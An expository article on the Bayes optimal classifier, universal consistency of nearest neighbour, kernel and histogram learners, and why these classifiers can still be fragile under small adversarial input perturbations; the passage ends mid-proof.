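# The Bayes optimal classifier as the large-sample limit of non-parametric learners, and why it can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbation

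## The best possible classifier, learners that vote locally, and perturbations of size r

The Bayes optimal classifier gives every input its most probable label. No other rule is right more often on data from the same source. Computing it requires the exact label probabilities, which are known only in invented examples, so it serves mainly as a benchmark. A large family of learning methods approaches its accuracy as the training data grow. The oldest of them is the nearest neighbour rule, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges proposed in 1951. These methods are called non-parametric because they predict from the labels of nearby training points instead of fitting a fixed set of parameters, as a linear classifier or a neural network does.

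All of this concerns inputs that reach the classifier unaltered. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) gives the example of an adversary who puts up a slightly defaced stop sign so that an autonomous vehicle recognises it as a yield sign. Even if a classifier is the most accurate possible on ordinary signs, that accuracy alone does not determine whether it would withstand such an attack.

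### Data, labels and the Bayes optimal classifier

An example consists of an input x, a point in d-dimensional space, and a label y, which is +1 or −1. We draw x from a probability distribution μ over the space, then assign it the label +1 with probability η(x) and −1 with probability 1 − η(x). The function η is called the regression function, and μ and η together define the data distribution. If η(x) is 0 or 1, the input determines the label. Otherwise, identical inputs can have different labels, just as two patients with the same test results may have different illnesses.

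The support of the distribution is the region where data can occur. Formally, x belongs to the support if every ball around x, however small, has positive probability under μ.

A classifier f assigns a label to each input, and its accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y on a fresh example. The Bayes optimal classifier, g, predicts +1 where η(x) ≥ 1/2 and −1 where η(x) < 1/2. The proof that g has the highest accuracy takes two lines:

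1. At a fixed x, the prediction +1 is right with probability η(x) and the prediction −1 with probability 1 − η(x), so no prediction is right with probability above max(η(x), 1 − η(x)), which g attains.
2. Since g does at least as well as f at every x, it does at least as well on average over μ.

Where f and g disagree, f gives up |2η(x) − 1| in the probability of being right. That is nothing at all where η(x) = 1/2 and everything where the label is certain. The error rate of g itself is the Bayes error,

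R* = average over μ of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)),

and no amount of data or ingenuity brings a classifier below it.

The running example from here on has inputs uniform on the interval [0,1] and η(x) = x, so an input at 0.9 has the label +1 with probability 0.9, and an input at 0.5 is equally likely to have either label. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) uses this distribution as a test case for nearest neighbours. The Bayes optimal classifier predicts +1 when x ≥ 1/2 and −1 otherwise. Its accuracy is the average of max(x, 1 − x) over the interval, which is 3/4, so R* = 1/4. A classifier with its threshold at t has accuracy 1/2 + t − t². Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, because inputs between those points are almost equally likely to have either label.

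The rule g depends only on η, but the Bayes error also depends on μ. If η(x) = x as before but the inputs are spread evenly over just [0, 0.1] and [0.9, 1], the threshold at 1/2 is still optimal and R* drops to 5%. The gap between the two intervals is now outside the support, so how a classifier labels it doesn't affect accuracy. For this reason Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri treat the Bayes optimal classifier as undefined in the gap, but an adversary can still push an input there.

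### Three learners and their common form

A learner has no access to η and must build a classifier from n training examples, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), drawn independently from the data distribution. The three standard non-parametric learners all take some kind of vote among the training labels near the input, and they differ in what counts as near.

The k-nearest neighbour rule finds the k training points closest to x and predicts the majority label among them. With k = 1, it predicts the label of the closest point.

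To classify a point x, a kernel classifier gives each training point xᵢ a vote of weight K(d(x, xᵢ)/h), where d is the distance, K is a fixed function called the kernel, and h is the bandwidth. The weight usually falls with distance, and h sets how fast. A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(u) = exp(−u²). If K(u) is 1 up to u = 1 and 0 beyond, the classifier takes a majority vote among the training points within distance h of x.

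A histogram rule divides the space into cells and labels x by a majority vote of the training points in its cell. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) analyses a version that starts with one cube around the whole sample, splits any cube that holds more than a set number of training points into 2^d equal cubes, and repeats until no cube is over the limit. An empty cell gets a default label, which is −1 in this version.

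Each of these is a weight function. A weight function assigns to every training point a weight wᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, with the weights at any x summing to 1, and predicts

+1 if w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ > 0, and −1 otherwise.

The weights may depend on the positions x₁, …, xₙ but not on the labels. For k-nearest neighbours, the weight is 1/k for each of the k closest points and 0 for the rest. For a kernel classifier, it is the point's strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. For a histogram rule, each training point in the same cell as x has weight one divided by the number of training points in that cell, and all other points have weight 0. Because all three learners share this form, a theorem about the weights can cover all of them.

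A small example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the running example produced five training points at 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90, with labels −1, +1, −1, +1 and +1, and we want to classify x = 0.42. The histogram rule here starts with the cell [0, 1) and splits any cell with more than three points, so it stops at [0, 0.5) and [0.5, 1).

| Learner | 0.10 (−1) | 0.30 (+1) | 0.45 (−1) | 0.70 (+1) | 0.90 (+1) | Weighted sum | Prediction |
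|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-nearest neighbour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3-nearest neighbours | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | +1/3 | +1 |
| Gaussian kernel, h = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.59 | −1 |
| Gaussian kernel, h = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.11 | +0.11 | +1 |
| Histogram, at most 3 per cell | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | −1 |

The Bayes optimal label at 0.42 is −1. Three-nearest neighbours gets it wrong because the third neighbour lies at 0.70, well over the threshold, and the wide kernel fails for much the same reason. The histogram rule also uses three points but avoids this error because its cell happens to end at 0.5. Five points are far too few to show which learner is better. With more data, each learner can use many voters that are all close to x, provided that k, h or the cell size changes with n at a suitable rate. All three learners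 then converge to the accuracy of g.

Decision trees and random forests are local in the same sense. As *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) explains, a tree predicts from the training points that share a region with x, and a forest averages many trees. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) even classes both as nearest neighbour methods whose distances come from the training data. But they fit the weight-function form less neatly. The usual algorithms use the labels to choose where to split, and according to *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015), the exact weights behind the original random forest algorithm are unknown. The clean results there are for simplified forests whose trees are grown without using the labels.

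### An adversary who moves the input by at most r

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The adversary here wants the classifier to output a different label. It acts only after training, and may replace a test input x with any x′ within distance r, the perturbation radius (some papers write ε). Wang and colleagues assume a white-box adversary, which knows the type of classifier, its parameters and the whole training set. A black-box adversary can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Assuming a white-box adversary is cautious, because a classifier that no fully informed adversary can fool is also safe from those who know less.

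The choice of distance matters in high dimensions. The Euclidean norm, or ℓ₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a perturbation of ℓ∞ size r can change every coordinate by r. In an image of 784 pixels, that is a Euclidean distance of 28r. Wang and colleagues use the Euclidean norm for mathematical simplicity. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use ℓ∞ in their 2020 experiments, as is common in research on adversarial examples. The two norms are equal in one dimension, as in the running example.

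A norm can also be a bad fit for the data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, point out that if every feature is 0 or 1, any two different inputs are at ℓ∞ distance 1. The distance then can't separate similar inputs from dissimilar ones, and the idea of a small perturbation has no useful meaning. They propose transforming the features and measuring distance in the new space.

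An adversarial example for f at x is an input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), and the closest one is the optimal adversarial example. Its distance from x is the robustness radius of f at x, written ρ(f, x). In the five-point sample above, the 1-nearest neighbour rule changes its label halfway between neighbouring points with different labels, at 0.2, 0.375 and 0.575. At x = 0.42 the nearest of these is 0.375, so the robustness radius is 0.045. The radius depends on the classifier and the input, not on the method of attack, so no attack can succeed if the adversary's budget is below it.

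Finding the robustness radius can take a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues use the fact that many non-parametric classifiers divide the space into convex regions with flat sides and give each region one label. For 1-nearest neighbour, each training point has one region, which contains everything closer to that point than to any other. To find the nearest adversarial example to x, they find the closest point to x in each region with a different label, and take the closest of those. This is quick for 1-nearest neighbour and for a single decision tree, but the number of regions for k-nearest neighbours grows like n^k, so for larger k and for big forests they search only some of the regions. The result is still a real adversarial example, but it may not be the nearest.

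### Astuteness: accurate and robust at once

Wang and colleagues observe that only a constant classifier has a robustness radius of at least r everywhere. If a classifier uses both labels, we can move from an input with one label to an input with the other in steps shorter than r. At least one of these steps changes the label, and the input at the start of that step has a robustness radius below r.

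Asking for robustness only at inputs drawn from μ is more reasonable, but it does not remove the difficulty, since a constant classifier still scores 100%. In the running example the classifier that always predicts +1 is perfectly robust and right half the time. Robustness has to come together with accuracy, and the measure that combines them is astuteness, also called robust accuracy. The astuteness of f at radius r is

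Aᵣ(f) = probability that f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance r of x,

where (x, y) is a fresh example. An input counts in favour of f only if f labels it correctly and the adversary cannot change that. (Some papers require a robustness radius of at least r instead, which differs only for inputs at distance exactly r from a change of label.) At r = 0 the adversary cannot move, the only x′ is x itself, and astuteness is accuracy. As r grows, astuteness can only fall or stay level.

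The definition keeps the label y fixed while x moves. This is clearly right for a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which still means stop. In the running example it is more of a convention, because moving an input from 0.45 to 0.55 puts it where +1 is the more likely label.

Two classifiers can rank one way by accuracy and the other way by astuteness. On the running example, the 1-nearest neighbour rule from the five-point sample has an accuracy of 0.67, above the constant classifier's 0.5. Its astuteness is about 0.52 at r = 0.05 but only about 0.37 at r = 0.1, where the constant classifier still has 0.5. It is this low at r = 0.1 because the two middle intervals, (0.2, 0.375) and (0.375, 0.575), are too narrow to hold more than a single point that is 0.1 away from both ends.

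Astuteness is also harder to measure than accuracy, which requires only a set of labelled test examples. Wang and colleagues note that measuring astuteness requires a guaranteed lower bound on the robustness radius, and in their experiments they estimate astuteness by running standard attacks. Such an estimate can be too high, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists.

### Does convergence to the Bayes rule bring robustness?

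If a learner's accuracy approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier as the sample grows without limit, does the learner also become robust? Wang and colleagues use "distributional robustness" to mean the robustness a training method reaches with unlimited data, and they separate it from the robustness lost because a sample is finite. A shortfall in distributional robustness is more serious because collecting more data will not fix it.

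The answer depends partly on g, which may have many inputs close to a change of label. It also depends on how the learner approaches g, because a classifier can nearly match g's accuracy and still have much lower astuteness. In the running example, reversing the labels that the threshold at 1/2 assigns on ten intervals of width 0.0001, centred at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, lowers the accuracy from 0.75 to 0.7495, a loss that no ordinary test set would reveal. But every input in [0,1] is then within 0.05 of one of these intervals, so the astuteness at r = 0.05 is zero.

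## Why nearest neighbours and related methods converge to the Bayes optimal classifier

Fix and Hodges proposed the nearest neighbour rule in 1951 and began the study of how it behaves on large samples. The error rate Rₙ of the classifier that a learner builds from n random training examples varies from sample to sample. A learner is consistent if the average of Rₙ over samples of size n tends to the Bayes error R* as n grows, and strongly consistent if Rₙ itself tends to R* with probability one. A universally consistent learner is consistent for every data distribution, so we can rely on its convergence without knowing anything about μ or η.

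### One neighbour: at most twice the Bayes error

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out the limit for k = 1. As n grows, the training point x′ nearest to the input x comes arbitrarily close to it, so η(x′) is nearly equal to η(x). The label of x and the label of x′ then behave like two independent tosses of the same biased coin, which gives +1 with probability η(x). The rule errs when the two tosses differ, and this has probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). Writing E for the average over μ, the error rate therefore tends to

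R₁ = E[2η(x)(1 − η(x))].

To compare this with R*, let m(x) = min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), which is the chance that the Bayes optimal classifier errs at x. Then 2η(1 − η) = 2m(1 − m), so R₁ = 2E[m] − 2E[m²]. The average of m is R*, and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. Hence

R* ≤ R₁ ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

The one-nearest-neighbour classifier thus has at most twice the Bayes error in the limit. The gap between R₁ and the upper bound is twice the variance of m, so R₁ reaches the bound only when the labels are equally noisy at almost every input.

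In the running example, the label is certain at the ends of the interval and a fair coin flip in the middle. The 1-nearest neighbour error converges to the average of 2x(1 − x), which is 1/3. The Bayes error R* is 1/4, so the upper bound 2R*(1 − R*) is 3/8. Some later papers state the bound as an equality. For example, Wang and colleagues give the limiting accuracy of the 1-nearest neighbour rule as 1 − 2R*(1 − R*), which would be 5/8 here instead of the correct 2/3.

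The running example is simple enough for an exact answer at every sample size. An exercise in Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, gives the average error with n training points as

1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

The nearest-neighbour error is 0.5 with one training point, 0.363 with five and 0.3335 with a hundred. After that, more data make almost no difference, and the error stays one third higher than the Bayes error.

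Cover and Hart assumed that η is continuous at every point of the support, except possibly at points that have positive probability. Devroye and colleagues prove the limit for every distribution in their textbook, and one of their examples shows how general this result is. In the example, a fair coin determines the class of each input. On heads, x is drawn uniformly from [0,1], which gives an irrational number with probability one, and is labelled −1. On tails, x is drawn from a distribution that gives every rational number positive probability, and is labelled +1. Every interval in [0,1] contains inputs of both classes, but η is always 0 or 1, so R₁ = 0 and the nearest neighbour rule's error tends to zero. This happens because a given rational eventually appears in the training data, and for a given irrational the probability that its nearest training point is rational tends to zero.

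### Why k must grow while k/n shrinks

With noisy labels, one neighbour falls short of R* because it relies on one toss of the coin. Taking a vote among k neighbours helps. For a fixed odd k, the limiting error is the chance that the majority of k tosses differs from one further toss, and the textbook shows that it is at most R*(1 + √(2/k)). In the running example it works out to

1/4 + 1/(4(k + 2)),

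which is 0.333 for k = 1, 0.300 for k = 3, 0.286 for k = 5 and 0.2525 for k = 99. It approaches the Bayes error but does not reach it at any fixed k.

Giving the closest neighbours more weight does not help in the large-sample limit, because all k neighbours are then so close to x that their labels are equally informative. For odd k, no other fixed weights do better than equal ones. If three neighbours have weights 1, ρ and ρ², the rule has the same limit as the ordinary 3-nearest neighbour rule when ρ is above 0.618. When ρ is below 0.618, the first neighbour outweighs the other two together, so the rule has the same limit as the single nearest neighbour rule.

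So k has to grow with n, but it must not grow too fast. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0,1], the label is +1 on [0, 0.1] and −1 everywhere else, and k is always half the sample. Even at x = 0 the voters come from the whole of [0, 0.5], and four fifths of them have the label −1. The rule predicts −1 everywhere and errs on 10% of inputs for ever, though R* = 0. (The running example is too symmetric to reveal this problem: with k = n/2 the change of label still settles at 1/2.)

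The remedy is to let k tend to infinity while k/n tends to zero, for example by setting k = √n. With a million training points in the running example, this gives a thousand neighbours, nearly all within about 0.0005 of the input. The condition k/n → 0 brings the neighbours close to the input x for any distribution. If x is in the support, a ball of any radius a > 0 around it has some positive probability p. The ball will contain about pn training points, which eventually exceeds k, so all k neighbours lie within a of x.

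### Stone's theorem

The convergence proofs by Fix and Hodges and by Cover and Hart assumed some regularity in the distribution. Stone's theorem, in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977), needs no such assumption and applies to weight functions in general. As before, wᵢ(x) is the weight of training point xᵢ in the vote at x. The learner is universally consistent if the following conditions hold for every distribution of the input, with averages taken over both the training sample and a fresh input x.

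1. Limited influence: there is a constant c such that, for every non-negative function f with a finite average, the average of w₁(x)f(x₁) + … + wₙ(x)f(xₙ) is at most c times the average of f(x).
2. Locality: for every distance a > 0, the average total weight of the training points farther than a from x tends to zero.
3. Many voters: the average of the largest single weight tends to zero.

Locality excludes rules that keep using distant points as the sample grows, such as a vote among the nearest half of the sample. The requirement of many voters excludes a fixed k, because the largest weight then stays at 1/k. Limited influence prevents a small, unrepresentative set of training points from having a large share of the votes across the whole space.

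The proof treats the vote as an estimate of η. Let ηₙ(x) be the total weight of the training points labelled +1, so the learner predicts +1 when ηₙ(x) > 1/2. If the learner disagrees with the Bayes optimal classifier g at x, then η(x) and ηₙ(x) lie on opposite sides of 1/2, and the distance from η(x) to 1/2 is at most |η(x) − ηₙ(x)|. A disagreement at x costs |2η(x) − 1| in accuracy, which is twice that distance. Therefore

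Rₙ − R* ≤ 2E|η(x) − ηₙ(x)|,

and it is enough to show that the estimate is close to η on average.

The estimate can be wrong because it averages random labels rather than the probabilities behind them. The labels are drawn independently, so their errors partly cancel. The mean square of the remaining error is at most the expected value of w₁(x)² + … + wₙ(x)². Since the weights sum to 1, this is at most the expected largest weight, which tends to zero as the number of training points that vote grows.

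The estimate can also be wrong because the votes come from the training points xᵢ, so they reflect η(xᵢ) instead of η(x). If η is continuous, locality makes this error vanish as the sample grows. If it is not, we can replace η with a continuous function η* whose mean squared difference from η is below any chosen ε > 0. This adds a mean squared error of at most ε at the input and, because of limited influence, at most cε at the training points. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the error vanishes in this case too.

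For k-nearest neighbours, two of the conditions are easy to check. The largest weight is 1/k, which tends to zero as k grows, and the previous argument about balls gives locality when k/n → 0. Limited influence requires a geometric argument that no training point can be a neighbour of too many others. We can cover the space around a point z with cones that have their tips at z and are narrow enough that any two directions within a cone differ by at most 60 degrees. If two points lie in the same cone at different distances from z, the farther one is closer to the other point than to z. So z can be the nearest neighbour of at most one point per cone, and among the k nearest neighbours of at most k points per cone. The number of cones depends only on the dimension, so it serves as the constant c. A line needs two cones, and d dimensions need at least 2^d.

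The k-nearest neighbour rule is therefore consistent for every distribution on d-dimensional space when k → ∞ and k/n → 0. According to Devroye and colleagues, it was the first rule proved to be universally consistent. *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates* (Devroye, Györfi and colleagues, 1994) later strengthened the result to convergence with probability one.

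Stone also showed that, when the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the three conditions are necessary for consistent estimation of a regression function. Classification is easier and can succeed with less. For example, the 1-nearest neighbour rule is consistent whenever R* = 0, even though it gives all the weight to a single neighbour. To guarantee robustness, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri strengthen one condition, requiring locality to hold uniformly over a ball around the input.

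### Kernel classifiers and histogram rules

Similar results for the other local learners followed Stone's. Spiegelman and Sacks (1980), in *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression*, extended universal consistency to window estimates, which average the labels within a distance h of the input, as a kernel classifier does. The bandwidth h must tend to zero so that the averaged labels come from points close to the input, but slowly enough that nh^d tends to infinity, because the number of training points within h of a typical input is roughly proportional to nh^d.

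Devroye and colleagues prove that a histogram rule with cubes of side h is universally consistent under the same two conditions. They derive this from a theorem about any partition of the space that does not depend on the labels. The theorem requires the cell containing a random input to shrink to a point and the number of training points in that cell to grow without limit. The histogram rule in the previous section splits any cube with more than a set number of points, so its cubes have no fixed side length and its conditions concern that number instead.

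| Learner | Keeps the voters close | Provides enough voters |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | k/n → 0 | k → ∞ |
| Kernel with bandwidth h | h → 0 | nh^d → ∞ |
| Histogram with cubes of side h | h → 0 | nh^d → ∞ |
| Histogram that splits cubes with more than k points | k/n → 0 | k → ∞ |

In high dimensions the two requirements are hard to meet together at realistic sample sizes. If a million inputs are spread uniformly over the unit cube and each cell needs a hundred voters, a cell can be as narrow as 0.0001 in one dimension but has to be about 0.4 wide in ten. Such a cell covers 40% of the range of every coordinate, which is too wide for the vote to be local.

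### No rate of convergence holds for every distribution

Universal consistency does not bound how large n must be for the error to get close to R*, and no learner has such a bound that holds for every distribution. Devroye and colleagues prove that, for every learner and every sequence a₁, a₂, … that starts at 1/16 or below and decreases to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution with R* = 0 on which the learner's average error is at least aₙ at every sample size n.

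In the distribution that defeats the learner, the inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a coin toss permanently fixes each number's label. A sample of n examples contains at most n different numbers. The learner can only guess the labels of the rest, and on average half its guesses are wrong. If the probabilities of the numbers fall slowly enough, the numbers above n always have a total probability of at least 8aₙ, so the learner's average error is at least 4aₙ. A further argument shows that some single labelling makes the error large enough at every n.

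Restricting μ does not help, because the same result holds for inputs uniform on [0,1], even if η is infinitely differentiable. To get a rate, we have to assume a bound on how fast η can change, and we cannot confirm that assumption from the training data.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, replaced a universal rate with a bound that depends on the distribution. The k nearest neighbours of x fill a ball with probability mass of about k/n, whatever its radius, and the average of their k labels fluctuates by about 1/√k. The rule should therefore be right at x if the average of η over balls of this mass is on the correct side of 1/2 by more than the fluctuation. The inputs that fail this test make up the effective boundary.

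More precisely, fix a probability p and a margin Δ. An input with η(x) > 1/2 is in the interior of the +1 region if the average of η is at least 1/2 + Δ over every ball around x up to the smallest one with probability p. The interior of the −1 region is the mirror image, and the effective boundary is everything else. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the learner disagrees with g on a share of inputs no larger than

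δ + the probability of the effective boundary,

where p is slightly above k/n and Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/k), or 1/2 if that is smaller.

In the running example, the effective boundary is the interval from 1/2 − Δ to 1/2 + Δ, as long as p is small. With n = 100,000, k = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, Δ is 0.023. So in at least 99% of samples the classifier disagrees with g on at most 5.6% of inputs. Most of that 5.6% lies close to 1/2, where disagreeing with g reduces accuracy only slightly. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta also prove a lower bound of a similar form, so errors near the boundary are not just an artefact of their proof.

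The bound turns into a rate once we make two assumptions. The smoothness assumption is that η changes between x and x′ by at most a constant times q^α, where q is the probability of the ball around x that reaches to x′. The margin assumption is that inputs with η within t of 1/2 have a total probability of at most a constant times t^β. If k grows like n^(2α/(2α+1)), the average of Rₙ − R* is at most a constant times

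n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+1)).

The running example has α = β = 1, so k should grow like n^(2/3). The bound then shrinks like n^(−2/3), so a thousand times more data makes it a hundred times smaller.

The value of α depends on the dimension d, because the probability of a ball of radius s is roughly proportional to s^d. If η changes at most in proportion to distance and the inputs are spread fairly evenly, α is about 1/d. With d = 10 and β = 1, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/6), so a thousand times more data makes it only about three times smaller. This matches the best rate any learner can achieve under the usual versions of these assumptions. If η is smooth and also stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2, the probability of disagreement with g falls much faster, exponentially in n.

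### Where nearest neighbours fail, and how to restore consistency

The k-nearest neighbour rule needs only distances, so we can apply it to curves, strings or any other objects with a metric, but whether it remains consistent depends on the space. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta prove that it does if, for any bounded measurable function and almost every x, the function's average over a ball around x tends to its value at x as the ball shrinks. All finite-dimensional normed spaces meet this condition. When it holds, the rule is consistent if k → ∞ and k/n → 0, and strongly consistent if k also grows faster than log n.

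In some infinite-dimensional spaces, the standard k-nearest neighbour rule provably fails to reach the Bayes error. The cone argument breaks down in infinitely many dimensions because one point can be the nearest neighbour of any number of others. For example, the points at distance 1 from the origin along each positive coordinate axis are √2 apart from one another, so the origin is the nearest neighbour of them all. *Universal Bayes Consistency in Metric Spaces* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2019) points out another problem, which can occur even in the widely used Gaussian Hilbert spaces, infinite-dimensional spaces with normally distributed inputs. As a ball around a point shrinks, the average label inside it may not approach the label probability at that point.

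Their remedy is a learner named OptiNet. For a given scale γ, it picks training points that are at least γ apart until no more will fit. It gives each chosen point the majority label of the training points that are closer to it than to any other chosen point, then runs the 1-nearest neighbour rule on the chosen points with their new labels. OptiNet repeats this with γ set to each distance between two training points and keeps the scale with the lowest upper bound on the error. One could also choose the scale with a separate validation sample. The whole procedure takes time proportional to n².

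The method works because the number of chosen points grows more slowly than n at any fixed γ, so the average number of voters per chosen point keeps growing. Hanneke and colleagues prove that OptiNet is strongly consistent for every distribution on any metric space that is "essentially separable". A space is essentially separable if every probability distribution on it puts all its probability on a part where some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. The spaces used in statistics and machine learning all have this property.

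Whether any other metric spaces exist is an open question, and most set theorists believe that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it. Hanneke and colleagues show that if such spaces do exist, no learner is universally consistent on them, so OptiNet is universally consistent on every metric space where any learner can be.

### Correct at a random input, not throughout a ball

These theorems are all about Rₙ, an average over inputs drawn from μ. If the excess Rₙ − R* tends to zero, so does the probability that the learner disagrees with g at a randomly drawn input, leaving aside inputs with η(x) = 1/2, where both labels are equally good. But an adversary chooses inputs deliberately, and astuteness at radius r depends on every point within r of the input.

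The difference matters even for a learner that meets Stone's conditions, because k may grow as slowly as we like. Suppose that in the running example k is only 25 when n is a million. At x = 0.7, the probability that most of the 25 neighbours have the wrong label is 1.75%. But the interval from 0.695 to 0.705 contains about 10,000 training points, which form 400 separate groups of 25 neighbours. Each group determines the predicted label somewhere in the interval, and on average seven of the 400 have a wrong majority. An adversary who can move the input by 0.005 will almost certainly find a point where the prediction is wrong.

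To exclude this we need uniform convergence, in which the largest error of the estimate, not just the average, tends to zero. If |ηₙ(x) − η(x)| is below t at every x, the learner agrees with g wherever η is more than t from 1/2, including at any such point an adversary could reach. This stronger property requires stronger assumptions. Devroye proved it for a class of nearest neighbour estimates, under additional conditions on the noise, in *The Uniform Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimators and Their Application in Optimization* (1978). Wang and colleagues obtain uniform control over all balls by letting k grow at least like √(dn log n), which is about 3,700 neighbours for a million points in one dimension, ignoring constants. They leave open whether k must be this large.

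Without uniform convergence, even unlimited data may not make a consistent learner robust. In the running example, reversing any consistent learner's predictions on the ten intervals from the end of the previous section, now each of width 1/n, changes its error rate by at most 10/n, so the modified learner is also consistent. But once n is large enough, its astuteness at r = 0.05 stays at zero.

Consistency does not constrain how a learner labels sets of probability zero. In the variant of the running example with no inputs between 0.1 and 0.9, a consistent learner can label that gap arbitrarily at every sample size.

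## Why the Bayes optimal classifier need not be robust

A learner that avoided all these problems and agreed with the Bayes optimal classifier g at every point would have the same astuteness as g, which can be as low as zero or as high as g's accuracy.

The label g(x) depends only on η(x), whereas astuteness depends on whole balls. Let S₊ be the set of inputs x for which a classifier f predicts +1 everywhere within r of x, and let S₋ be the same for −1. Yang and colleagues write astuteness as

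Aᵣ(f) = ∫ η(x) dμ(x) over S₊ + ∫ (1 − η(x)) dμ(x) over S₋.

When r = 0, the two sets cover the whole space and the formula gives the accuracy, which we can maximise one point at a time. When r > 0, changing f at a single point can remove every input within r of that point from both sets. In the running example, switching g's prediction only at x = 0.8 leaves the accuracy at 3/4 but lowers the astuteness at r = 0.1 by 0.16, because every input between 0.7 and 0.9 is now within 0.1 of a point where g predicts a different label.

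That change was artificial, but g can be fragile without it, for three reasons. First, the function η may cross 1/2 within distance r of many inputs. Second, in high dimension, most inputs may lie near the boundary whatever its shape. Third, every labelling outside the support is equally Bayes optimal, including very fragile ones.

### Label probabilities that cross 1/2 within reach

In the running example, g changes its label at 1/2. An input x above 1/2 + r is out of the adversary's reach, and g is right there with probability x. The inputs below 1/2 − r are the mirror image, and the adversary wins everywhere in between. The astuteness of g is therefore

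Aᵣ(g) = 2 ∫ x dx from 1/2 + r to 1 = 3/4 − r − r²,

which is 0.64 at r = 0.1. The vulnerable band has width 0.2, yet the adversary gains only 0.11, since the labels in the band are close to coin tosses and g would have been wrong on almost half of them anyway. At r = 0.207 the astuteness of g has dropped to 1/2. Beyond that radius, a classifier that always predicts +1 is more astute than g.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give a much more extreme case in their 2020 paper. The inputs are again uniform on [0,1], but

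η(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) sin(4πx/r).

(The paper omits the second 1/2, which would let the "probability" range from −1/2 to 3/2. The argument is the same with the correction.) This function completes a cycle every r/2, so g changes its label every r/4. For r = 0.1, there are 40 intervals of width 0.025. The average of |sin| over a cycle is 2/π, so the accuracy of g is 1/2 + 1/π, or about 0.82. But g assigns both labels within distance r of every input, so its astuteness is zero. The adversary only needs to move an input by r/4. The constant classifier has an accuracy of only 0.5, but its astuteness is also 0.5.

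Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri doubt that different classes usually lie very close together in real data. Yang and colleagues, including Chaudhuri, say that most real datasets are not well separated. These views are compatible because a few close pairs with different labels are enough to keep a dataset from being well separated, while g loses astuteness only in proportion to the share of inputs near its boundary.

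### In high dimension, most inputs can lie near the boundary

Consider two equally likely classes in d dimensions. Given the label y, each coordinate of x is an independent normal variable with mean ya and standard deviation σ, so the classes have their centres at (a, …, a) and (−a, …, −a). By symmetry, g predicts the sign of the sum of the coordinates. For the label +1 this sum has mean da and standard deviation σ√d, so the accuracy of g is Φ(a√d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of r does best to move every coordinate by r against the label. This shifts the sum by dr, which gives

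Aᵣ(g) = Φ((a − r)√d/σ).

With a = 0.1, σ = 1 and d = 900, a single coordinate predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.54, but all 900 together give an accuracy of 0.9987. Astuteness is 0.93 at r = 0.05, 0.5 at r = 0.1 and 0.001 at r = 0.2. A shift of 0.1 is only a tenth of a coordinate's standard deviation. The adversary succeeds because all 900 shifts push the sum the same way. If we add 0.1 or −0.1 to each coordinate at random, the shifts mostly cancel and accuracy hardly changes.

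The ℓ∞ distance from x to the boundary is the absolute value of the sum divided by d, which is about 0.1 for a typical input. Two inputs from the same class usually differ by more than 4 in at least one coordinate, so the inputs are far from one another even though nearly all of them are close to the boundary. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes the same effect for any linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x. Changing each coordinate by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ is enough to flip the label, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If w has Euclidean length 1 and a random direction, ‖w‖₁ grows with the dimension, so the necessary change is typically small.

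When r is below a, no classifier is more accurate than g against the adversary in the Gaussian example. If the adversary moves every coordinate by r against the label, the data become two Gaussian classes with centres at ±(a − r, …, a − r). The most accurate classifier for those classes is correct with probability Φ((a − r)√d/σ), which g attains against this adversary.

The boundary does not have to be flat. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a bound for every classifier on the unit sphere in d-dimensional space, with distance measured along the surface. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and let V be the highest density of that class relative to the uniform density. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified or within r of a different label with probability at least

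1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(d − 1)r²/2).

The proof has three steps:

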